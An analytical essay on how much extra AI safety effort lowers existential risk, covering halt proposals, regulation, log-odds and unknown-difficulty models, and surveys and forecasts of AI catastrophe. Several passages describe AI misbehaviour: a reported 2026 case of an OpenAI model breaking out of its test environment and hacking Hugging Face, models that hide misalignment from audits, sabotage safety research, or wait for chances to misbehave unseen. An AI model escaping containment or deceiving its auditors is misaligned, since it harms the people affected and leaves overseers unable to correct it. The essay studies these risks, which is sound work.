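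A halt's weakness is that it has to last. Mowshowitz reports that *AI 2040* decided against an indefinite halt because the agreement seemed likely to be unstable. Lifland's figures put the risk at 28% under Plan A and 75% in a race. If a halt were completely safe while it lasted, but a breakdown returned the world to a race, the halt would need at least a 63% chance of holding for as long as necessary to beat Plan A. The required chance would be lower if researchers used the extra years well. An *AI 2040* author told the commenter that a halt was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A."

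### What each kind of effort can do

Technical research can lower the risk under every plan, but it covers only some of the dangers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) divides severe risks from AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A technique that made AI systems pursue exactly the goals their developers chose would deal with misalignment, but it would not stop a developer from choosing bad goals. It might also make misuse easier, because the systems would be more obedient when used as weapons.

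Companies also have to apply the research to the systems that matter, through safeguards such as testing a model before release, limiting what it can do unsupervised, and having other AI systems monitor it. Safeguards take money, computing power and time. Kokotajlo compares them to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. A company in a close race may therefore know how to make its system safer and still decide not to.

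Regulation can reduce that pressure by holding every competitor to the same limits. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving only 20% for research and development. He also wants chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers. He now thinks the United States should begin with rules at home and then invite China to match them. He thinks Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Lifland expects domestic regulation to lower the risk by only 5 points more than voluntary restraint by the leading company would, perhaps because it gains less than half a year.

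Slower development gives the other kinds of effort time to work. Kokotajlo expects that researchers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reconsider, and perhaps retrain a system with a different design. A few months would not be enough for that, and he doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone. Like Karnofsky, he hopes that honest AI systems of roughly human ability will do much of the work. He believes a few years might be enough with an enormous number of them thinking at a hundred times human speed. If those systems were secretly misaligned, the extra years would do much less good, and people might trust research that the systems had sabotaged.

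How well governments can slow AI down depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. Large data centres are hard to hide. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in centres that countries could declare and inspect, and that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. The commenter who favoured a halt worried that researchers would publish a much more efficient way to train AI, after which a superhuman system could run on modest hardware. Inspecting data centres would then achieve little. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of research findings, while *AI 2040* recommends making almost all research public so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices.

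Another reader thought the danger of a sudden discovery was small because about 90% of progress in AI methods depends on large-scale computing. The two positions lead to opposite policies on secrecy. Secrecy would also make cheating easier, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, either could use it without the other finding out. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, proposed that governments instead sharply limit the supply of chips and worry less about new methods. This approach might delay superintelligence by 15–30 years in many possible futures.

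### From fewer failures to lower risk

In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo in an interview why developers couldn't learn from each incident like this and make the next one less likely, without needing years. He replied with Karnofsky's worry that a capable misaligned system might behave well until it was too late to correct it. Engineers ordinarily learn by seeing what went wrong, and he thinks the most dangerous failures may not be visible in time.

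On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a process that depends heavily on finding such failures. Researchers audit a model at several points in training with many methods at once, including attempts to read its internal workings. If they find signs of misalignment, they identify the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until, as far as they can tell, the finished model is well aligned.

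A clean audit result is hard to interpret. Suppose 100 models go through this process. At first 50 are aligned, 30 are misaligned in ways that the audit detects, and 20 are misaligned in ways that it misses. Researchers retrain the 30 until all of them pass. If retraining corrected their goals, the number of misaligned models has fallen from 50 to 20. If it only taught them to hide the signs, 50 are still misaligned. The audit finds no failures in either case. Using several independent methods makes hidden misalignment less likely, because a model that has learned to give reassuring answers may still show signs of misalignment in its internal workings. Researchers can also keep one method out of the retraining process and use it only for a final check.

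An improvement in today's models may reduce the risk of catastrophe by a much smaller proportion. It has to carry over to much more capable systems, developers have to adopt it, and misalignment has to be a large part of the danger. Suppose a new technique halves the rate of misalignment in current models, with a 50% chance of working equally well on future systems and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Suppose also that the companies that adopt it account for 60% of the misalignment risk, and that misalignment accounts for 70% of the total risk. The technique then removes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about a tenth, of the baseline risk. For someone with a baseline of 40%, that is about 4 percentage points, although readers of a headline about halving misalignment might expect 20.

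Four points would still be an extraordinary achievement for one technique, and the calculation leaves out some benefits of experiments. Anthropic says that if its researchers kept failing in the same way, they would change their plans and try to explain why alignment seemed so difficult. That explanation wouldn't make any model safer by itself, but it could persuade governments to slow down. Karnofsky had a similar hope for research into the internal workings of AI. He imagined a system that misbehaves and is then trained until it seems perfectly well behaved. Researchers later discover that it is checking each situation for a chance to misbehave unseen. One convincing example of this kind might do more to improve safety standards than many models that passed every test.

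## When does extra effort help most?

Baseline risk limits how much extra effort can raise the chance of survival. An estimated 95% chance of survival without further effort leaves at most 5 percentage points to gain, while an estimate of 5% leaves up to 95. This limit doesn't determine how much the next grant or researcher adds, which depends on how the chance of survival responds to effort. Two simple models of that response give quite different answers.

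### If effort adds steadily to the log-odds

Let p be the chance of survival, so that the log-odds of survival are ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 95% chance about 2.9, and a 5% chance about −2.9. Suppose each unit of effort adds a fixed amount, b, to the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × effort,

where a is the log-odds with no further effort. On a graph of survival against effort, this makes an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and nearly flat again at the top. The derivative of the log-odds with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)), so a small gain in log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times that gain. It follows that

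change in survival per unit of effort = b × p × (1 − p).

The slope is 0.25b when survival is 50% and 0.0475b when it is 5% or 95%. If $10 million of work added 0.01 to the log-odds, it would raise survival by 0.25 points at 50% and by about 0.05 points at 5% or 95%. Larger steps are less symmetrical. A project that doubled the odds of survival would raise survival from 5% to 9.5%, from 50% to 67%, or from 95% to 97.4%.

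Yudkowsky's advice to count gains in log-odds makes most sense near the bottom of this curve, where real progress barely changes the probability. He has written that he worked hardest when survival seemed to be around 50%, where he thought the curve was steeper, and eased off somewhat when it looked much lower. If two projects start from the same chance of survival, the one that adds more log-odds also adds more probability, so the choice of scale may matter more for morale than for choosing between them. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepts the goal of maximising log-odds for the sake of argument, but finds the talk of dying with dignity demotivating.

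Karnofsky places humanity higher up the same curve. He argued in 2023 that people might survive without handling AI well. He added that things could still go many different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable in such a situation.

The marginal effect depends on b as well as on a person's place on the curve, and people can disagree about both. If one person puts survival at 95% and b at 0.1, while another puts survival at 50% and b at 0.01, the optimist should expect nearly twice as much from a unit of effort.

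The effect of extra effort also depends on why someone says 50%. Suppose Dan thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of survival, or hard, with a 5% chance. His overall figure is 50%, but both cases fall on flat parts of the curve, so the average slope is 0.0475b instead of 0.25b. In general, the average slope is b × (p(1 − p) − V), where p is the overall chance of survival and V is the variance of that chance across the possible cases. Karnofsky's claim therefore requires not only that the outcome be uncertain, but also that it depend on what people do and not mainly on technical facts that nobody has discovered yet.

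### If nobody knows how much effort is needed

In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered problems such as fusion power or machine superintelligence, where people don't know even the order of magnitude of the resources needed. He assumed that people solve a problem completely once they have spent some amount of resources, D, and not at all before then. As a rough test, a problem qualifies if, for every number X, people give at most a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X.

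People who are that unsure should have beliefs that form a broad, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat box, known as a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling of the difficulty is equally likely to contain D. If the box runs from x to y, the chance that a total effort of z is enough is the share of the box that z covers:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

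Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. A total of 1,000 researcher-years gives a 25% chance of success, 10,000 gives 50%, and 100,000 gives 75%. Each doubling adds ln 2 / ln 10,000, or about 7.5 percentage points, but later doublings take more work. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 1,000 researcher-years, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 takes 100,000. At a total of z researcher-years, one more adds about 1/(9.21 × z) to the chance of success, where 9.21 is ln 10,000. An extra researcher-year therefore adds a hundred times less at a total of 100,000 than at 1,000.

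If a problem has a deadline, z has to include all the work anyone will do before then. A researcher who expects the field to grow quickly should therefore expect one more year of work to have a smaller effect than it would if the field stayed its present size.

Under the model, failure also changes how much further effort helps. If people have spent 10,000 researcher-years without success, and would have recognised it, they can rule out the lower half of the box. All the probability then lies in the upper half, so each later doubling adds about 15 points instead of 7.5. At 500,000 researcher-years, the model treats one more doubling as certain to work, because that doubling reaches the end of the box. But long failure could just as reasonably convince people that they had set the upper limit too low. They also might not recognise success in AI safety, since an AI system that passes every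 audit may still be hiding something.

A 2026 forum post, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, tried to quantify such a range. It used chatbots to estimate that steam-engine safety took 15,000–30,000 person-years, that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million, and that AI safety has so far received 3,600–27,000. If the work to date is 10,000 person-years and the requirement lies anywhere from there to 3.5 million, the next doubling has about a 12% chance of being enough. The inputs are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

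Some evidence suggests that returns are logarithmic across whole fields, where people work on many separate problems instead of one. In a later post, Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on them grew exponentially, as would happen with logarithmic returns. He expects returns to be better than logarithmic at the very start of a field and worse near its end. AI safety is young enough that it might still get the better returns.

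*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (Kwa, 2022) uses the same assumption to argue against very large differences in how readily problems respond to effort. Thomas Kwa starts with a typical problem, which has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. If the problem were ten times harder to make progress on, the same 10% chance would require ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. If it were ten times easier, a single doubling would solve it. He thinks most problems worth considering fall between those limits. The argument doesn't cover problems that are impossible or that nobody knows how to attack, and one reader noted that MIRI puts AI alignment in roughly the second group.

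### Where the models disagree

The table compares the value of one extra unit of effort at three levels of survival. In each column, the value at 50% survival is set to 1. The last two columns use boxes that span a factor of 10,000.

| Chance of survival | Log-odds model | Unknown difficulty: same range, different amounts of work | Unknown difficulty: same amount of work, different ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
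| 5% | 0.19 | 63 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.016 | 1 |

In the third column, everyone agrees that the problem needs between 100 and 1,000,000 units of work. The pessimist expects people to do only about 160 units, while the optimist expects about 630,000, so an extra unit is worth far more to the pessimist. In the last column, everyone expects people to do 10,000 units. The pessimist gives a 5% chance of success because they think the problem is harder, needing between about 6,300 and 63 million units, but an extra unit is worth the same to all three.

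A low chance of survival is a strong reason for extra effort if it is low because few people are working on the problem. If it is low because the problem is hard, the log-odds model implies that extra effort helps less than it would at 50%, while the unknown-difficulty model implies that it helps just as much.

Part of this disagreement comes from assuming a flat distribution of difficulty. A more realistic, hump-shaped distribution has thin tails, so doubling effort adds little when total effort is still far below the likely difficulty. One compromise is to let the log-odds of survival rise by b each time the natural log of total effort rises by one. If p is the probability of survival and z is total effort, each extra unit of effort then raises p by about b × p × (1 − p) / z. A doubling still helps most when survival is near 50%, but for a given p, each unit helps more in a small field.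 This seems closer to the truth than either simple model, although nobody has measured b for AI safety.

### What would break both models

Both models assume that each bit of effort makes some difference. A reader of Kwa's post gave the COVID vaccine as a counterexample. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have given the world an appreciable chance of vaccinating billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. An inspection agreement between countries could have a similar threshold, because inspecting half the large data centres does little if a dangerous project can move to the other half.

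Some kinds of work also help much more in combination. Suppose survival requires both a technical solution and companies willing to use it, each with an independent 10% chance, so the chance of survival is 1%. Raising either chance to 20% adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, while raising both adds three. Cotton-Barratt makes the related point that one part of a research problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, in which case progress on the other parts hardly helps.

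Shah described a bottleneck of this kind to Wiblin. Shah's team at Google DeepMind mostly knows what it should do, but has trouble getting safety measures into Gemini, the company's main AI model. Gemini has perhaps a hundred competing requirements, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another. An extra engineer who can get an obvious measure adopted may therefore do more good there than an extra researcher with a better idea.

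Extra effort can even increase the risk. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company must avoid safety-motivated research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. For example, training models on human feedback makes them better at following instructions and easier to sell, and researchers have long argued about whether it counts as safety work.

In the unknown-difficulty model, even a small loss of time can outweigh a useful result. Suppose the field does 2,000 units of work a year, and a project adds 100 units but helps companies reach dangerous AI sooner. The project does more harm than good if it brings that deadline forward by more than about 18 days. By the same arithmetic, a policy that safely delayed the deadline by a year would be worth 2,000 units of work.

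Funders often can't tell in advance whether a project will help. A commenter on Kwa's post recalled that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, had said that almost every intervention he looked into was as likely to do harm as good. Someone who agrees with him can't assume that b is positive, and may want to pay for better evidence before more work.

### Easy, intermediate and hard cases

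Anthropic divides the possibilities into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenarios, the methods available in 2023 are mostly enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, controlling a system much more capable than people is essentially impossible, so nobody should build one.

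Anthropic expects safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, which fits the log-odds model. If survival is 95%, 50% and 5% likely in the easy, intermediate and hard cases, and each case is equally likely, the intermediate case accounts for about 72% of the benefit of extra effort. But if the hard case is more than about five times as likely as the intermediate one, most of the benefit comes from the hard case, even though the same effort raises the chance of survival less there.

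The most useful kind of work also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, Anthropic would put more effort into other problems, such as misuse and the disruption of society. If it is very hard, Anthropic says its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods can't work and to persuade the world's institutions to prevent dangerous development. MIRI, which thinks the problem is very hard, said in a 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

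Hedging across all three cases is difficult when a project helps in one and does harm in another. Anthropic argues that it must study the most capable models because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in them. That research could prevent a catastrophe if the problem is moderately hard, but building those models might help cause one if the problem is close to impossible. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the moderately hard case, because its argument for building the models is strongest there.

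Evidence about the difficulty of alignment is hard to interpret, because a pessimistic scenario may look like an optimistic one until AI becomes very powerful. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger wrote that most current models seemed fairly well aligned, but that developers had mainly met problems they could see and check, and had not yet had to supervise systems whose work was too complex for people to understand. He was most worried about training AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which can reward gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he had put the chance that this would cause a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and in 2025 he thought the danger had barely had a chance to appear. He became more optimistic that models would not become misaligned just by learning to predict text, and lowered his estimate of that danger from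 5–10% to 1–5%.

### When to do the work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued that research on a specific danger is often worth more when done later. Early researchers may pick the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. He thought this could make early research worth less than a tenth as much as later research. Work that improves a movement's direction, trains people or attracts new ones is more valuable early, because its effects can build up. He also noted that some research projects have many stages to complete in order, which is a reason to start them early.

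Ord was writing when a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. His advice works better if that date is far off than if it is close. In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum asked readers whether people should have put more into growing the community over the previous decade and less into research. One reader leaned toward yes because the community still had too few skilled and influential people for problems of this size. Another thought that people who expect AI very soon had too much influence on the discussion.

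Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued for preparing for AI to arrive early, even if that is unlikely. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety, so each unit of work counts for more. He compared arrival within 20 years with arrival 20 to 70 years away, using median guesses from a handful of colleagues. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that later arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures makes work aimed at early arrival 3.3 times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival. If work instead attracts further work in proportion to what people have already done, the ratio falls to about two-thirds, because later arrival had already received about three times as much work.

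Those guesses are now more than ten years old. If someone today thought the two periods equally likely and kept the other numbers, work aimed at early arrival would be 15 times as valuable by the first calculation and 3 times by the second. The other numbers have surely changed too, so this mainly shows how much the answer depends on when people expect powerful AI.

Shah expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up research into more capable AI, provided that companies spend enough computing power on safety. The two kinds of research are similar, and he thinks they will be even more similar by the time AI can do much of either. He therefore sees limited value in preparing now for automated safety research, and would rather work on present problems and adapt later.

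He doubts that governance will keep pace. Governance requires different skills, which AI may not acquire as quickly, and people who work in it may not want to hand much of it to AI. He told Wiblin that finding ways to speed up governance would be one of his top two choices if he had to change careers.

Suppose AI compresses five years of technical progress into one. If Shah is right, safety research still gets five years' worth of work before the next generation of systems arrives, but governance gets only one. In the unknown-difficulty model with a range of 100 to 1,000,000 units, cutting total governance work from 10,000 units to 2,000 would lower its chance of success by about 17 percentage points. Each additional unit would then raise that chance by five times as much. Governance work done before the acceleration would be especially useful if laws and agreements have to go through stages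 that can't be sped up.

Hubinger agrees that AI should eventually do most of the research on the hard parts of alignment, but he wants people to start on them before then. People would first have to align the AIs doing the research, which might require solving some of the same problems. They would also need enough experience to know what to automate and to judge the results. He thinks people may still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive, and that a race between companies could leave too little time to start then.

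## Have surveys and forecasters been asked the two questions separately?

Hardly anyone has asked the two questions separately about existential catastrophe. Most surveys ask for a single probability and leave respondents to assume whatever safety work they expect. Two recent studies asked the same experts for the risk with and without further safeguards, but both were about disasters that humanity would survive.

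### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of machine learning researchers and has asked them about extinction in several ways. In one question, researchers assume that high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The wording appears in Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a market where traders bet on the next median answer. Another question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

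AI Impacts puts the median answer at 5–10%, depending on the framing. Some of the difference may arise because the wordings cover different outcomes. A lasting worldwide dictatorship could be "extremely bad" without extinction, and some people might not think that losing power to AI is bad at all. Neither wording specifies how much safety work people will do, so the answers are estimates of overall risk.

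AI Impacts has also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. This question is closer to asking about the value of more work, but the answers show only whether respondents want more or less research, not how much they think it would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% might want much more research because so few people do it, and someone who thinks the risk is 90% might want less because they consider research hopeless.

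Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other backers who have supported campaigns about existential risk. Some researchers suspect that this influenced how AI Impacts framed the survey's questions. The best way to check would be to give different wordings to randomly chosen groups. If wording only moves the median between 5% and 10%, it matters much less than the disagreement among the researchers surveyed.

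*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the disempowerment question and compared their answers with those of 1,321 researchers. The models were trained on human writing, which includes many published estimates, so their answers aren't 241 independent opinions. The question also didn't specify a level of effort, so each model had to assume one.

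*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) focuses on the beliefs behind such estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 answered. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives four of the nine.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
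|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

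The first two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that people exaggerate the risk and that researchers should worry about it. A survey that asked only about the size of the risk would miss this overlap.

These ratings measure attitudes, so they don't give a value for either part of P(doom). They do suggest why baselines differ, since anyone who believes people can always switch AI off will expect little danger even without further effort. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name, which refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Learning about such ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely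 to read about them. The sample can't show which effect is larger, because the response rate was 10% and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

### Rob Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons.

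| Reason | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | 20% | About 30% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | 30% | About 40% |

These two questions don't split P(doom) into baseline risk and the effect of effort. Bensinger explained that the research question compares our future with that of a similar world that makes an enormous effort. He suggested imagining ten thousand of the best researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone builds AGI. The answer is therefore roughly the overall risk minus the risk that would remain after that effort, which is the improvement still available. The answer to the question about deployers' intentions is the overall risk from misalignment. Neither answer gives the baseline, because Bensinger didn't ask what would happen if safety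 research stopped.

Clara, the imaginary optimist, put the overall risk at 20%, and her programme would leave a risk of 10%. If that programme were Bensinger's enormous effort, she would answer the research question with 10%, even though her achievable reduction is 80 points.

Respondents also imagined different kinds of effort. One gave 15% for too little research and 30% for misalignment, because they imagined researchers handing over a blueprint that AGI's builders might ignore. This respondent would have given about 30% to both if the same researchers built the first AGI themselves. Another gave 20% and 90%, because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. A third gave a higher figure for research than for misalignment, reasoning that such a massive effort might also prevent coordination failures such as nuclear war.

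Answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%. One reader suspected that some of the highest came from people who had misread the questions. For example, if there is a 50% chance that humanity does too little research, and a 60% chance of a terrible outcome if it does too little, the chance of both is 30%. Someone who overlooked the first probability would answer 60%. But the same reader knew at least one person who held such extreme views, so misreading can't explain all of the high answers.

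In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied in 2021, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10% on the research question.

At about the same time, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett surveyed people in AI safety and governance. They asked about existential catastrophe from AI in general, a broader question that should have produced higher figures than Bensinger's, but their median of 10% and mean of 23% were lower. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports that 75 of the 135 people they contacted responded, so the two samples may have differed. The two surveys also defined the bad outcome differently. One of Bensinger's respondents noted that, under Bensinger's wording, a wonderful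 future could still be "drastically less" than an even better one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* says that the 10% in the Carlier survey would rise to about 25% without a directed effort to prevent catastrophe, which would give the pair of numbers that other surveys lack. The 25% is doubtful, however, because someone who worked on the survey wrote in a comment on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that it "wasn't intended to understand respondents' views on interventions."

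### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, recruits specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasters in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The event and the deadline are clear, but each forecaster again assumed whatever level of effort they expected, so this is another estimate of overall risk.

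The institute also regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

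| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts are split by the speed of progress, not by safety effort, so the 8-point gap by 2100 is not necessarily the benefit of deliberately slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be harder than expected, and that could be safer than a treaty that countries secretly break. Both columns also include whatever precautions the experts expect. Some wrote that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before an accident could kill a tenth of humanity.

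The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a forecast of effort, like q in the simple split, though one restricted release is much less than a programme. Two forecasts of catastrophe, one assuming such restrictions and one assuming none, would come much closer to separating baseline risk from the effect of effort.

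The panel's answers also depend strongly on which outcome the question describes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and members of the public 35%. A journalist could call the experts' 62% the chance of an AI disaster, but it is more than twelve times the same experts' estimate of a global catastrophe by 2050 with rapid progress.

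### Business as usual against mitigation

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The main question, as given by MIT FutureTech, was "Assuming Business as Usual, how likely is each of the following levels of harm". Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, then did the same for a world with "pragmatic mitigations".

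Under business as usual, governments and companies keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. This resembles a baseline that holds effort at today's level. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm from five of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | About 45% |
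| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | About 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | About 39% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% | About 58% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | About 47% |

On these figures, ordinary precautions would remove roughly half of the danger, though none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. But these catastrophes are far smaller than doom. Either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count, and one very destructive hurricane can cause losses that large. The risks also overlap, so adding up the rows would count some disasters more than once.

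Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" because details, such as a share of national income, might have influenced the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might expect a 10-point reduction from voluntary testing and another from strict international law, so a funder can't tell which policy to pay for. Larger risks also have more room to fall, so the researchers can't tell whether those risks are easier to reduce.

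Another drawback of asking the same person about both worlds is that most people would assume a scenario called "mitigation" ought to be safer and lower their answer accordingly. The researchers could test for this by showing each scenario to a separate, randomly chosen group and comparing the average answers.

### The biological risk study

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute avoids much of this vagueness. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants then revised their estimates for worlds where AI had gained particular abilities, and for worlds where governments and companies had responded with particular safeguards. The median expert's answers are in the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models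 and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| What forecasters assumed | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but both safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under one safeguard, companies have to keep their most capable models private, so that nobody can download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Under the other, the law in major economies requires firms that make synthetic DNA and similar molecules to check who their customers are and what they order.

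The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but it is an overall risk, because it allows for the chance that AI will gain dangerous abilities and for any precautions people might take. The closest figure to a baseline risk, meaning the risk with no further effort, is 1.25%, and the closest to the risk under a programme is 0.4%. The achievable reduction is therefore 0.85 percentage points, about two-thirds of the risk. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the safeguards would save at least 850 expected lives in that year.

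This study comes closest to the split because forecasters know the event, the year and the safeguards, and consider the same AI ability with and without those safeguards. Holding the ability constant also makes forecasters less likely to confuse the effect of safeguards with what their presence suggests about the risk. In an ordinary forecast, strict DNA screening might be a sign that AI had become dangerous. Here the forecaster already knows that half of non-experts can make influenza virus, so they learn less from the safeguards. The safeguards might still be a sign of something else, such as a recent attempt by a terrorist.

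The table doesn't give the chance that governments and companies will adopt the safeguards, or what it would cost to make adoption more likely. It also combines the two safeguards, so someone who could pay only for DNA screening wouldn't know how much of the 0.85 points to expect from it. And the table covers deadly epidemics rather than existential catastrophes, so a safeguard that stops careless amateurs might do little against a well-funded group trying to kill everyone.

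If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes the virology test, the chance they give AI of passing can't be more than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The figures in the table are medians from many people, so they needn't fit together exactly, but most participants did expect AI to reach this level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025. A forecaster who gave those two answers and accepted that result would have had to raise their overall estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

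Later evidence pointed the other way. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much AI models help people with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the result. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of an epidemic in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the risk of an epidemic would be about twice as high.

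The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial result and one another's answers. This is encouraging if the result persuaded them, but less so if they copied each other. Researchers could tell which happened by showing some forecasters only the trial result.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

A 2026 essay argues that no amount of ordinary evidence can give an unprecedented catastrophe like AI doom a "canonical" probability, meaning one that all reasonable scientific approaches would eventually agree on. An asteroid strike can have one even if nobody has ever seen such a strike, because astronomers agree on the physics and each observation of the asteroid's path moves them toward the same answer. People who argue about AI disagree about how the catastrophe would happen, and both sides usually expected the events of the past year, so those events rarely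 bring them closer to agreement.

Ten quiet years before powerful AI can leave a disagreement about whether AI will destroy humanity almost unchanged. Suppose each of those years has a 99% chance of passing quietly if AI will destroy humanity, and a 100% chance if it won't. Someone who starts out 90% confident that it will has odds of 9 to 1. After ten quiet years the odds are about 8.1 to 1, so they are still 89% confident. Someone who started at 10% is now at about 9%.

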